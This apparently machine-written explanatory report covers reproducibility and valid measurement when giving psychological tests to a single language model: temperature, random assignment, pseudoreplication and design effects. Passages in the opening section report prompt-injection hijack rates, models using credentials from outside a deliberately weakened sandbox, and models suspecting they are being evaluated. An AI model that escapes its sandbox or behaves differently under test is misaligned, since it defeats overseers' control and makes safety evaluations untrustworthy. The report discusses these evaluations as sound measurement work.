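# Psychological testing of a single language model: reproducibility and valid measurement

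## What does it mean to give a language model a psychological test?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2022, researchers have been giving them tests that psychologists wrote for people, including personality inventories, reasoning puzzles, moral dilemmas and classic experiments on judgement. The results look much like results from people. A model gets a score for extraversion, or makes a well-known reasoning error on some percentage of trials, and the researchers report this as a fact about the model.

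A short script can easily give a model a whole inventory thousands of times. Working out what the resulting number describes is harder, and it depends on how the model turns a prompt, the text it receives, into a response.

### From prompt to response

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) describes as units ranging from a single character to a full word. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, which *Language models and psychological sciences* describes as the conditional probability of each potential next word given the words before it. A sampling step draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A response of 200 tokens takes 200 draws, each of which depends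 on all the earlier ones.

A setting known as the temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. At T = 1 the draw uses the probabilities as the model computed them. Lower values shift weight towards the front-runner. The formula has no value at T = 0, but by convention the software then takes the most probable token every time.

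When a language model produces the next token, it can take into account only what is in its context window. This includes the user's question, the model's earlier answers in the same conversation, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer or researcher places before the conversation. A new conversation starts with nothing from the old one in the window, unless a product feature copies in notes from earlier sessions.

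The rest of what shapes a response lies in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human raters' rankings of rival responses. Post-training matters a great deal for psychological tests because a score on a political or moral question may reflect a developer's decision. Lin expects a model trained for neutrality to continue the prompt "Mao Zedong was..." with neutral facts, and a model without such post-training to lean one way or the other depending on whether its training text came from English or mainland Chinese sources.

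A model version is one fixed set of weights, and a product name doesn't always identify a single version. Claude's developer, Anthropic, offers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). One name can also cover several models. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually replies. One test run with this filter on measured how often hostile instructions hidden in material Fable 5.1 reads during coding work could hijack it. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those requests and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. The overall rate reported for "Fable 5.1", 9.26%, therefore mainly measured Opus 4.8.

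That case was extreme because the test consisted of exactly the material that the filter screens for. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger such a switch on average. A personality inventory would probably seldom trigger one. Still, recording only the product name does not establish which model took the test.

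### One item, one hundred runs

An item is one question, scenario or task in a test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives "I worry about the future" as an example of a statement that a model might endorse. To administer this item, a researcher writes a prompt that explains a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), gives the statement, and asks for only a number.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model assigns a probability of 0.15 to "1", 0.50 to "2", 0.30 to "3", 0.05 to "4", and almost none to "5" or any other token. The sampling step draws "2", and the researcher's script stores a 2. If the item were reverse-keyed, so that agreement indicated a low level of the trait ("I feel calm about what lies ahead"), the script would subtract the answer from 6 before storing it. The model's "anxiety score" is the average of the stored values for all the anxiety items.

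A run is one response or conversation that the model generates from a fresh start. To run the item 100 times, the script sends the same prompt 100 times, each time into an otherwise empty context window. The weights and the text don't change, so the probabilities stay the same, apart from tiny numerical differences in the computation. The answers vary because each one is a separate random draw from those probabilities. The 100 answers should include roughly fifteen 1s, fifty 2s, thirty 3s and five 4s, with a mean near 2.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.77.

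Changing the temperature changes these figures even though the model stays the same. At T = 0.5 the same raw scores give probabilities of about 0.06, 0.68, 0.25 and 0.01. The mean barely changes, to 2.20, but the standard deviation falls to 0.54. At T = 0 every run returns a 2 and the standard deviation is zero. In a sample of people, the spread of answers shows how much people differ from one another. Here the spread depends at least in part on a setting the researcher chose. More runs give a more precise estimate of the probabilities for one prompt and one model version, so they are not equivalent to more participants.

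In practice, many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Two runs can diverge in the first sentence of that reasoning, so the chance of a "2" becomes an average over all the reasoning that might have come first. Some responses contain no digit, only a remark that an AI has no worries, and the researcher needs a rule for handling them. For free text, *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta et al., 2024) describes several ways to get a score, including instructing the model to put its final answer after an agreed marker, having a second model classify the response, or paying people to do it. The paper recommends comparing scoring methods where possible, since an effect may depend on the method.

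A single run can also be set up in different ways. A researcher with a 40-item inventory can put each item in its own empty context window or put all 40 in one conversation. In one conversation, the model's answer to item 1 is part of the text it uses to produce its answer to item 2. "We ran the test 100 times" could describe either procedure, and the two may give different scores.

### Tool, stand-in, object of study

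Psychologists use language models in three ways, and the same item can serve in each. A researcher may ask a model to read a patient's diary and rate how much worry about the future it contains, using the model as a tool to study the patient. Or the researcher may tell the model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio would, and use its answers in place of real nurses' answers. Lin (2024) quotes proposals of this kind that use the term "silicon samples", and mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users". Finally, the researcher may give the model the item to learn about the model itself.

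A model used as a tool works if its ratings agree with a trusted criterion, such as the ratings of trained clinicians, and a model used as a stand-in for people works if its answers match those of the people it replaces. Lin's 2027 review classifies this simulation of people as one branch of research on models as objects of inquiry, but its results can still be checked against human data. Claims about the model itself have no such outside standard. For example, nobody has a list of language models' true anxiety levels against which to check a questionnaire. This report is about the model as an object of study, and it covers the other two uses only where they help explain method.

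Researchers disagree about whether psychological words belong in such claims. Lin (2024) argues that a model has no opinions or beliefs to report. It models a distribution of token sequences, and a prompt is a request to compute a likely continuation. Hagendorff and colleagues reply to this sort of objection that mental terms don't correspond to specific sets of neural activations in people either, and that the terms are useful because they explain behaviour that a description of the machinery leaves obscure. Much of the method can proceed without settling this disagreement. Researchers who call a model risk-averse are, at a minimum, predicting its outputs on untried prompts, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong whatever one thinks about machine minds.

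The standards for judging such a forecast come from research on people. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the trait or ability it is named after. A high score on the item about worry may not indicate anything in the model that deserves to be called anxiety. Lin points out that anxiety in people presupposes a persisting self and a body that threats can harm.

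In experimental design, random assignment means allocating participants to conditions by chance, so that any differences between the groups before treatment are due to chance. The unit of analysis is the thing whose independent repetitions count as the sample size. In a drug trial, the unit is the patient, no matter how many blood samples each patient gives.

Research on humans usually relies on one of these two traditions. Lin argues that researchers studying a language model need both at once, because they often treat the same output as a measurement of a trait and as the result of an experiment. An unreliable measurement then undermines the experiment, and poor experimental controls can produce what looks like a trait.

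### From GPT-3 to a field

This line of work took off with GPT-3, a now very old model with 175 billion weights, trained on hundreds of billions of words. In June 2022, Binz and Schulz (2022) ran a series of classic psychology experiments on it in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. In the journal version, Binz and Schulz (2023) described their core idea as treating GPT-3 "as a participant in a psychological experiment". The experiments were attractive because psychologists had designed them to distinguish between different ways of solving a problem, whereas ordinary AI benchmarks mostly counted correct answers.

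Binz and Schulz first tested GPT-3 on 12 vignettes, short hypothetical situations with a question attached. They set the temperature to 0 so that each vignette had one fixed answer. Six answers were correct and six were mistakes that people commonly make. One vignette was Wason's card task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the problem is which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. GPT-3's answer, A and 7, was correct; most people choose A and 4. But when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, the answer changed to A and K. They also warned that GPT-3's training text probably included these famous problems or close variants of them.

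Partly for that reason, they moved on to new tasks generated by a program, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. They also tested GPT-3 for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. For the bias tests, they set the temperature to 1 and compared the probability of choosing an option across pairs of carefully matched problems. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases, including the framing effect, in which a preference shifts when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains.

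Stella, Hills and Kenett's *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models* (2023) credited this work with spurring the use of psychological frameworks to test language models. Thilo Hagendorff proposed the name "machine psychology" for the field in 2023. In the 2024 version of that paper, Hagendorff and colleagues distinguished it from benchmarking, which mainly aims to compare models and improve their performance. Researchers in machine psychology look for patterns in a model's behaviour and study what those patterns reveal about how the model arrives at its outputs.

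Hagendorff and colleagues were also wary of questionnaires from the start, because self-report scores shift so readily with the prompt. They advise treating these scores as a property of a particular model under a particular system prompt. They put more trust in experiments with a proper control, in which rival hypotheses predict different behaviours.

The field grew quickly, but much of the early research on "language models" covered only models from one company, OpenAI. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies dated from June 2022 to September 2023. Together, the studies used 34 tests to investigate 12 constructs, meaning traits or abilities such as personality, creativity or the capacity to reason about other people's beliefs. Twenty of the 25 tested GPT-3 or a later GPT model, and 17 of those 20 tested no other model. The review assessed the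 studies against seven requirements adapted from the professional standards for testing people and found shortcomings including a pervasive lack of reproducibility.

### When a developer relies on the score

For a few years, the results of such tests mattered little outside academic journals. Developers now use measured dispositions as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) is unlikely to be present unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. That assessment includes a large battery of behavioural tests, inspection of the model's internal activity, and reviews of its training and use.

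In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It explained in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Outside evaluators had caught these incidents, but the company's own behavioural tests had not. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it no longer relied on them enough to keep that rating.

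Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had weakened on purpose. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

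The percentage is constructed in the same way as the anxiety score. Each scenario is a test item, a script or a second model turns the response into a number, and the average is given the name of a disposition. A fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the newer model has a much weaker tendency to break out of its confines, or that it more often recognised an artificial scenario and behaved differently because of it. Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

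## What does random assignment do for people, and what is left of it with one model?

A psychologist writes two leaflets about the same operation. One says that 90 of 100 patients survive it, the other that 10 of 100 die. Readers rate how acceptable the operation is, from 0 to 10. The effect of the framing on a reader is the difference between the rating they would give after reading only the first leaflet and the rating they would give after reading only the second. The psychologist can't observe that difference, because someone who has read one leaflet already knows what it said when they read the other.

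The statistician Donald Rubin built a general account of cause and effect on this idea in the 1970s, and Holland (1986) stated it compactly in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Every unit u (a person, a household, a piece of laboratory equipment) has two potential outcomes, Yₜ(u) if it gets the treatment and Y꜀(u) if it gets the control condition. The causal effect on u is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

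Researchers usually get around this problem by estimating the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one individual. The average effect is E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), and the two terms can be estimated from different people. The treated group's mean can stand in for everyone's mean under treatment only if who gets the treatment is unrelated to how people would respond to it. Random assignment makes this assumption plausible.

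Take three readers, with invented ratings:

| | After "90 survive" | After "10 die" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | +2 |

No experimenter has this whole table. Suppose the psychologist draws one name at random to read the survival leaflet and gives the other leaflet to the remaining two. If the draw picks Ana, the data are 8, 2 and 3, and the difference in means is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. If it picks Ben, the difference is 6 − 5 = 1. If it picks Chloe, it is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. All three answers are wrong, and one has the wrong sign, but their average is exactly 2, the true effect, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. Larger groups bring the estimate from a single experiment closer to the true figure. If readers choose their own leaflet, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. When people like Ana always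 pick the survival leaflet and people like Ben and Chloe always pick the other, the estimate stays at 5.5 however many take part.

Even a perfect experiment leaves the last column of the table blank. The psychologist learns that the average effect is about 2, but not that Ben accounts for most of it. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully researchers estimate it. This warning applies to research on a single language model, because that model is the unit of interest.

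### Rerunning the same weights

Now put the leaflets to one model version. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after the survival leaflet the model gives ratings of 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, for a mean of 6.9. After the other leaflet it gives 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, for a mean of 5.6. Write x for the wording of everything in the prompt apart from the framing. The effect is then

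E[Y | x, treatment] − E[Y | x, control] = 6.9 − 5.6 = 1.3

Both terms describe the same weights starting from the same state, and a researcher can estimate both as precisely as the budget allows. With 1,000 runs of each prompt, the estimate will usually be within about 0.05 of 1.3. When a question has a fixed list of answers, a researcher can sometimes skip the repeated runs and read the probability of each answer directly from the model, as Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) did in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. These probabilities are the fractions that infinitely many runs would produce.

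All runs start out identical, so none is more likely to favour surgery than another, and only the random draws of tokens separate them. Assigning runs to leaflets by chance is therefore unnecessary, because there are no differences to balance. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same point formally. It fixes the model, the prompt template and the sampling settings, treats the response as a random variable, and allows any number of independent draws. Treatment in such a simulated sample counts as randomised by construction.

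The object of study is the model's distribution of responses, which researchers can sample under both conditions. Above temperature 0, the fundamental problem of causal inference still applies to each run, since a run that began with the survival leaflet never began with the other one. This does not harm the study, because a run does not exist before or after its response, and the aim is not to measure how susceptible a single run is to framing.

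Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, used this freedom on a large scale. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the descriptions of respondents to a Bank of England household survey (age, income, region and so on) and asked how prices had changed over the past year. Each described respondent answered with recent inflation figures in the prompt and again without them. In their notation, the effect for respondent i is

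τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ)

where g is the model's answer, t marks whether the figures are present, and xᵢ is the description. At temperature 0, including the figures raised the average answer from 3.18% to 10.76%. Anesti and colleagues write that they are "always able to observe the same subject under any treatment state", and conclude that their analysis need not rely on the potential-outcomes framework. The conclusion is a little too strong. Their formula is the framework's own definition of an individual effect. What has gone away is the missing half of the data.

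Besides the statistical solution, Holland's paper describes a "scientific solution" that applies to this kind of experiment. People use it whenever they flick a light switch, see the light come on, and conclude that the switch works, without a control group of other rooms. The inference assumes temporal stability, meaning that the response to a condition doesn't depend on when the condition is applied, and causal transience, meaning that going through one condition doesn't change the response to the next. A variant assumes unit homogeneity, meaning that two units respond alike, so one can receive the treatment and the other the control.

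In Holland's view, careful work can make such assumptions plausible but can't prove them. They are about as safe as they can be when the model's weights are stored on the researcher's own computer. The file doesn't change between runs, an empty context window contains nothing from the previous run, and two copies of the file are the same model. Temporal stability is less certain when a company hosts the model.

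### What is still worth randomising

Random assignment balances differences that exist before treatment. Fresh runs of one model don't differ in this way, except in when they take place. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) gave a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task through OpenAI's API, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1, and collected ten answers at each time point. Mean accuracy was 0.632 over the whole series, but accuracy varied with the time of day and the day of the week, and the daily pattern differed between weekdays. A researcher who ran all the survival leaflets on Monday morning and all the others on Saturday night could not separate any such drift from the framing effect.

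Shuffling the order of the calls fixes this by spreading both conditions similarly across all hours. Random assignment works here just as it does with people, except that the units are time slots. The evidence comes from one model on one task, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown, but shuffling a list of calls is easy.

The position of the answer options also matters, as GPT-3's changing answer to the card puzzle showed. For this reason, Anesti and colleagues scrambled the options separately for each simulated respondent. Randomizing isn't necessary when there are few options, because four options have only 24 possible orders and a script can run them all. Ten options have 3,628,800, so the researcher has to draw a sample. Lin points out that averaging over orders or labels reduces bias only to the extent that the effects of format are symmetrical. Lin also suggests a factorial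 design, which crosses the content of interest with features such as option order and labels so that the analysis can estimate the effect of each separately.

The figure of 1.3 comes from one question about one operation, and more runs would only make it more precise. To make a claim about the model's susceptibility to framing in general, a researcher needs many such questions, drawn at random from a pool defined beforehand. Unlike random assignment, this random sampling lets the researcher generalise from the items in the study to the pool they came from. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing generalisation on items in this way when a study covers only a few models.

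A pool of items also lets a researcher check whether an effect is constant, which is hard to do with people. Holland suggests dividing the population into parts and estimating the effect in each. With one model, the researcher can treat each item as a part and measure the framing effect on it as precisely as desired. If the effect is 1.3 for the leaflet about surgery and −0.4 for a leaflet about vaccination (again, invented figures), their average does not describe the effect for either leaflet.

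Shuffling cannot fix a faulty contrast, though. If the survival leaflet is also longer or more cheerful than the other, that difference is part of the treatment in every run.

### One trial per run, or many

Within-subject experiments use people as their own controls. Each participant goes through every condition, so stable differences between people drop out of the comparison. The drawback is carry-over from one condition to the next. Participants tire, improve with practice, remember what they said, or work out what the experimenter is after. Researchers can vary the order of conditions and hide the critical trials among irrelevant ones, but they can't make anyone forget the first half of the session. A model run from a fresh context retains nothing from earlier runs, so researchers can give the same weights both the treatment and the control and get a within-subject comparison free of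 carry-over.

Whether researchers use this option depends on how they lay out the conversation. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) presents a software package for running behavioural experiments on language models that supports both layouts described earlier. The one-trial-per-run design uses a separate conversation for every trial (one presentation of one item), and the multiple-trials-per-run design puts all the items in a single conversation. The package can shuffle the order of items within a run.

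Duan and colleagues used both layouts to test whether models guess a stranger's gender from the sound of an invented name, as people tend to do. The models completed fragments such as "Although Pelcra was sick" or "Although Pelcrad was sick", and the measure was how often they used a feminine pronoun. With many trials in one conversation, GPT-3.5 used one for 64% of the names ending in a vowel and 34% of those ending in a consonant. With one trial per run, the figures were 68% and 8%, so the gap doubled from 30 points to 60. It also grew from 27 points to 51 in Llama-2 7B and from 21 to 29 in Vicuna. Earlier answers may not explain all of the increase, because the instructions also differed. In the long conversation, they appeared once at the top and described the fragments as unrelated to each other. In the one-trial runs, they appeared next to the item.

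In an earlier study from the same group, *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) used a different one of the two designs for each of two models. They ran 12 preregistered language experiments on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion weights, with 1,000 runs per item. ChatGPT went through many trials per conversation, as a human participant would, partly because it was sometimes difficult to get a session with the chatbot in the winter of 2022–23. This design needed the same controls as a human experiment: filler trials, a random order, and separate lists so that no conversation contained two versions of the same item. Vicuna went through one trial per run, which made fillers and lists unnecessary.

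ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in 10 of the 12 experiments and Vicuna in 7. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's smaller size and its training. They may be right, but they also tested the two models under different conditions, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the models or the procedure.

Duan and colleagues recommend long conversations for strict replications of human experiments in which participants saw the items in sequence, and for studies of how earlier trials influence later ones. Two of Cai and colleagues' experiments were of the second kind. In one, the models read a sentence about a man accepting a post in an accountancy firm, and later had to name a word associated with "post". The experiment tested whether the earlier sentence would make them more likely to give a word related to jobs than one related to mail. Because this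 carry-over was the effect being studied, even Vicuna's single-trial runs had to keep the earlier sentences in the context window.

In a long conversation, random assignment also does part of what it does in studies of people. By the twelfth trial, two runs that began identically have accumulated different answers, so they differ before the twelfth prompt. Choosing that trial's condition at random keeps these differences from varying systematically with the treatment. The differences also affect the statistical analysis. Duan and colleagues included a term for variation between runs when they analysed the long conversations, but dropped it for the short ones, where each run had only one trial.

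### Is a run a participant?

So far, this report has treated the model as one unit that researchers can rerun, but not everyone does. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) asks whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary somewhat, or whether its token probabilities are a population from which each response draws one person. It reports that the literature had not settled this question, with some studies assuming the first view and others the second.

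The population view has some basis, because a model learned from text by an enormous number of people who disagreed with each other. A random draw from its output could conceivably resemble a random draw from those people. If it does, sampling from a model would have large advantages. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), which put a GPT-3.5 model through studies from a big replication project in psychology, mentions that large samples from a model are quick and cheap to collect, and free of the biases that arise in human samples when some people decline to answer or are never invited.

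Aher and colleagues applied the idea more carefully. They gave each simulated participant a title and a surname, so that runs differed by more than chance. One prompt, for example, recorded how "Ms. Olson" judged a sentence. With recent models, three of their four experiments reproduced the established human findings. One was the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects another's offer to split a sum of money. Acceptance varied consistently with the names and genders in the prompt. This supports the approach, because sampling noise alone would not produce a consistent relationship with names.

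But differences in output that line up with a name are effects of the name. "Ms. Olson" is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person, and it belongs to x in the notation above. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* and Anesti and colleagues both write it that way. A thousand surnames make a thousand prompts, and an average over them validly describes how the model's output depends on surnames. Personas don't restore the need for random assignment, because each one can be run in both conditions, as the simulated survey respondents were.

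Since the temperature sets part of the spread in a model's answers, the researcher can also tune the diversity of such a population. Anesti and colleagues compared their simulated answers with those of real households at several temperatures. The standard deviation of the simulated answers rose from 3.80 at temperature 0 to 5.58 at temperature 1.5, against about 4.77 among the households. So some setting in between would match the human spread almost exactly, but the match would say little about individuals: at every temperature, the correlation between a simulated respondent and the real one with the same description was between 0.03 and 0.05. (The scrambled answer options probably lowered it somewhat, as Anesti and colleagues acknowledge.)

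The fourth experiment by Aher and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the population view. It tested the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's independent guesses can be close to the truth because their errors scatter in different directions. With several recent models, there were no errors to average, as most simulated participants gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees centigrade. Aher and colleagues call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that post-training for truthfulness causes it, since some older GPT models didn't show it. Lin interprets it as the behaviour of one unified system of knowledge. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, giving simulated participants a thousand different names did not make them independent.

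In Lin's view, a model is neither a population of independently varying individuals nor quite like an individual participant. Runs from fresh contexts with the same prompt and settings may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, but they all share one set of weights and one training history, so averaging across runs doesn't remove the peculiarities of those weights. The workflow paper therefore classes treating single responses as independent participants as pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. Lin also thinks a model's repeated answers can't simply be averaged like those of an individual participant, because the response pattern changes with the temperature, the prompt and the model version.

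A model's answers depend on how and when someone asks, but so do people's, and psychologists still speak of individuals. *Machine individuality* (2026) shows one way to study models as individuals while accounting for this variation. It collected repeated word ratings from several models on 14 scales of the kind that psycholinguists use with people, and split the variation in the ratings into four parts: differences between words that the models share, a model's general tendency to rate high or low, a model's peculiarities in rating particular words, and the residual variation between repetitions. The peculiarities were coherent across scales, in that a model's peculiarities on 13 of them predicted its peculiarities on the remaining one better than a baseline built from other models did, with average ratios between 1.74 and 3.43. In this design the individual is the model, its repeated runs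 are measurements of it, and the only population is made up of models.

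## How many subjects are a thousand runs of one model?

If the model is the individual and its runs are measurements of it, then a thousand runs are not a thousand subjects. The effective sample size depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that one model version returns an average rating of 6.9 for one exact prompt about surgery, then every fresh run is a fair draw from the relevant distribution, and the sample size is 1,000. Most papers make broader claims. "This model is susceptible to framing" covers untested prompts, and "language models are susceptible to framing" covers untested models as well. The same thousand outputs provide far less information about either claim.

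### Leaf bags at the bottom of a lake

Ecologists have long had the same problem. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, describes a study of whether maple leaves decompose at different rates 1 metre and 10 metres down in a lake. The ecologist fills nylon bags with leaves and puts eight of them at a single spot at each depth. A month later, a significance test on the 16 bags shows a difference between the two groups. Hurlbert accepts this as evidence that the two spots differ. But two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, so the test is not evidence that depth matters. To learn about depth, the ecologist has to spread the bags over several places at each depth. The places are then the units that count, and the bags only measure decomposition at each place.

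Hurlbert named the mistake pseudoreplication and defined it as testing for an effect with an error term that doesn't fit the hypothesis. The error term is the amount of chance variation against which a test compares the observed difference. Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies and found the mistake in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

Many experiments on language models have this same design, in which the researcher writes one prompt for each condition and runs each prompt, say, 500 times. The prompts correspond to the spots in the lake and the runs to the bags. With 500 runs per prompt, a test will detect quite small differences between the two prompts, including differences that two phrasings of the same condition would also have produced. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that someone who simulates a network once and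 records a million data packets has "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the concept of pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, experimental controls and statistical independence. But Hurlbert's own version of the concept is fairly modest. It places the fault in the combination of design and analysis, so the same data can support one conclusion but not another. A researcher who only wants to say that these two prompts produce different answers can count every run.

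### The materials are a sample too

Psychologists found a related mistake in their own experiments. Suppose 50 people read 20 concrete nouns and 20 abstract ones, and read the concrete ones faster. The usual analysis averaged over the nouns and tested whether the difference would hold up with new people, but not whether it would hold up with new nouns, although the conclusion was about concrete and abstract nouns in general. Clark (1973) named the mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A factor is a fixed effect if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest, and a random effect if they represent a larger population, as these 40 nouns do.

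Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials. They found that tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, turning a nominal 5% into 50% or more. Nearly forty years after Clark's paper, Judd, Westfall and Kenny found in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that analyses still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account, despite numerous warnings.

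The mistake is more serious in a study of a single model. A psychologist who treats the nouns as fixed can still generalise to new readers, because the readers are also a sample. When one model is the only reader and the researcher treats the items and wordings as fixed too, only the sampling of tokens varies at random.

### What 1,000 outputs are worth

The loss can be calculated. Suppose a researcher writes k wordings of a question and runs each one m times. Let σ²_w be the variance between the wordings' true means, and σ²_e the variance between runs of the same wording. The variance of the overall average is

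Var = σ²_w / k + σ²_e / (km)

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first alone. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ²_w / (σ²_w + σ²_e), is the share of the variation in single answers that comes from differences between wordings. Dividing the variance above by the variance that km truly independent answers would give yields the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 wordings, 50 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 outputs therefore give as much information about the average over possible wordings as 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39, independent answers. A standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of about five. The table shows some alternatives with the same ρ.

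| Wordings | Runs of each | Outputs | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 40 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |

The first 100 outputs provide as much information as 33 independent answers, and the next 900 add the equivalent of only 6 more. Spreading the same 1,000 calls over 200 wordings would have provided more than eight times as much information.

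The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real values vary a lot. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), repeated answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correlated at 0.97, so two answers counted as only 1.015 independent ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer barely lowered the correlation, to 0.96. ρ also depends on temperature. At temperature 0, runs of the same wording hardly differ, so ρ is close to 1 and a thousand outputs from 20 wordings count as only about 20 independent ones.

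The correlation also depends on what the clusters are. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, analysed how many brands chatbots name when users ask for recommendations. Across 250 different questions, averages of five runs had a reliability of 0.96. Across five versions of one question about gifts, the figure was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. Converted to single runs, these are intraclass correlations of about 0.83 and 0.07. If the second figure applied to 20 wordings with 50 runs each, the 1,000 outputs would be worth more than 200 independent answers, because the versions hardly differed and most of the variation was noise that more runs could average away. The interval is too wide to rely on that, however, and Żatuchin concludes that these data can't fix a number of runs. (The data come from Żatuchin's own research group, whose protocol is part of a commercial product.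 An earlier version of the paper did recommend fixed numbers of runs, but the analysis behind them had used synthetic data by mistake.)

Items that a program generates from templates also form clusters. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) tested whether models share human illusions about how long events last, using 6,684 pairs of short scenarios built from 115 templates. The paper notes that pairs from the same template aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 6,684, but it doesn't estimate how much smaller. With about 58 pairs per template, even a correlation of 0.1 between pairs from the same template would reduce the effective sample to roughly 1,000.

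Occasionally a repeated run adds no information. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that the service relaying its requests had stored earlier responses. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned an exact copy of an old answer, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the copies because the log recorded an identifier for every response.

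### When both conditions share the wordings

So far the target has been an average score. An experiment estimates a difference between conditions, and here a single model offers a way to recover much of the lost precision. The researcher can put every wording through both conditions. A wording that raises all ratings by a point then raises them on both sides, and the shift drops out of the comparison. What remains is the variation in the effect itself from one wording to another. If σ²_d is the variance of the effect across wordings, then

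Var(effect) = σ²_d / k + 2σ²_e / (km)

Suppose each condition uses 20 wordings with 50 runs per wording, and the standard deviation is 1 both between wordings and between runs of the same wording. If the two conditions use different wordings, the standard error of the effect is 0.32. If they use the same wordings, the standard error is 0.06 when the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.23 when that standard deviation is 1.

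A study can therefore estimate an effect precisely even when scores depend strongly on wording. The reverse is also possible, because wordings with similar average scores can produce quite different effects. The researcher has to measure σ²_d by testing several wordings in both conditions, since it can't be estimated from one wording, however many runs there are. If σ²_d is close to zero, extra runs are again a good way to make the estimate more precise.

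The same holds for items. The invented effects of 1.3 and −0.4 for the surgery and vaccination leaflets would mean a large σ²_d across items. A study that used only the surgery leaflet could not reveal that variance, however many wordings it tested.

### Why Cohen's d doesn't carry over

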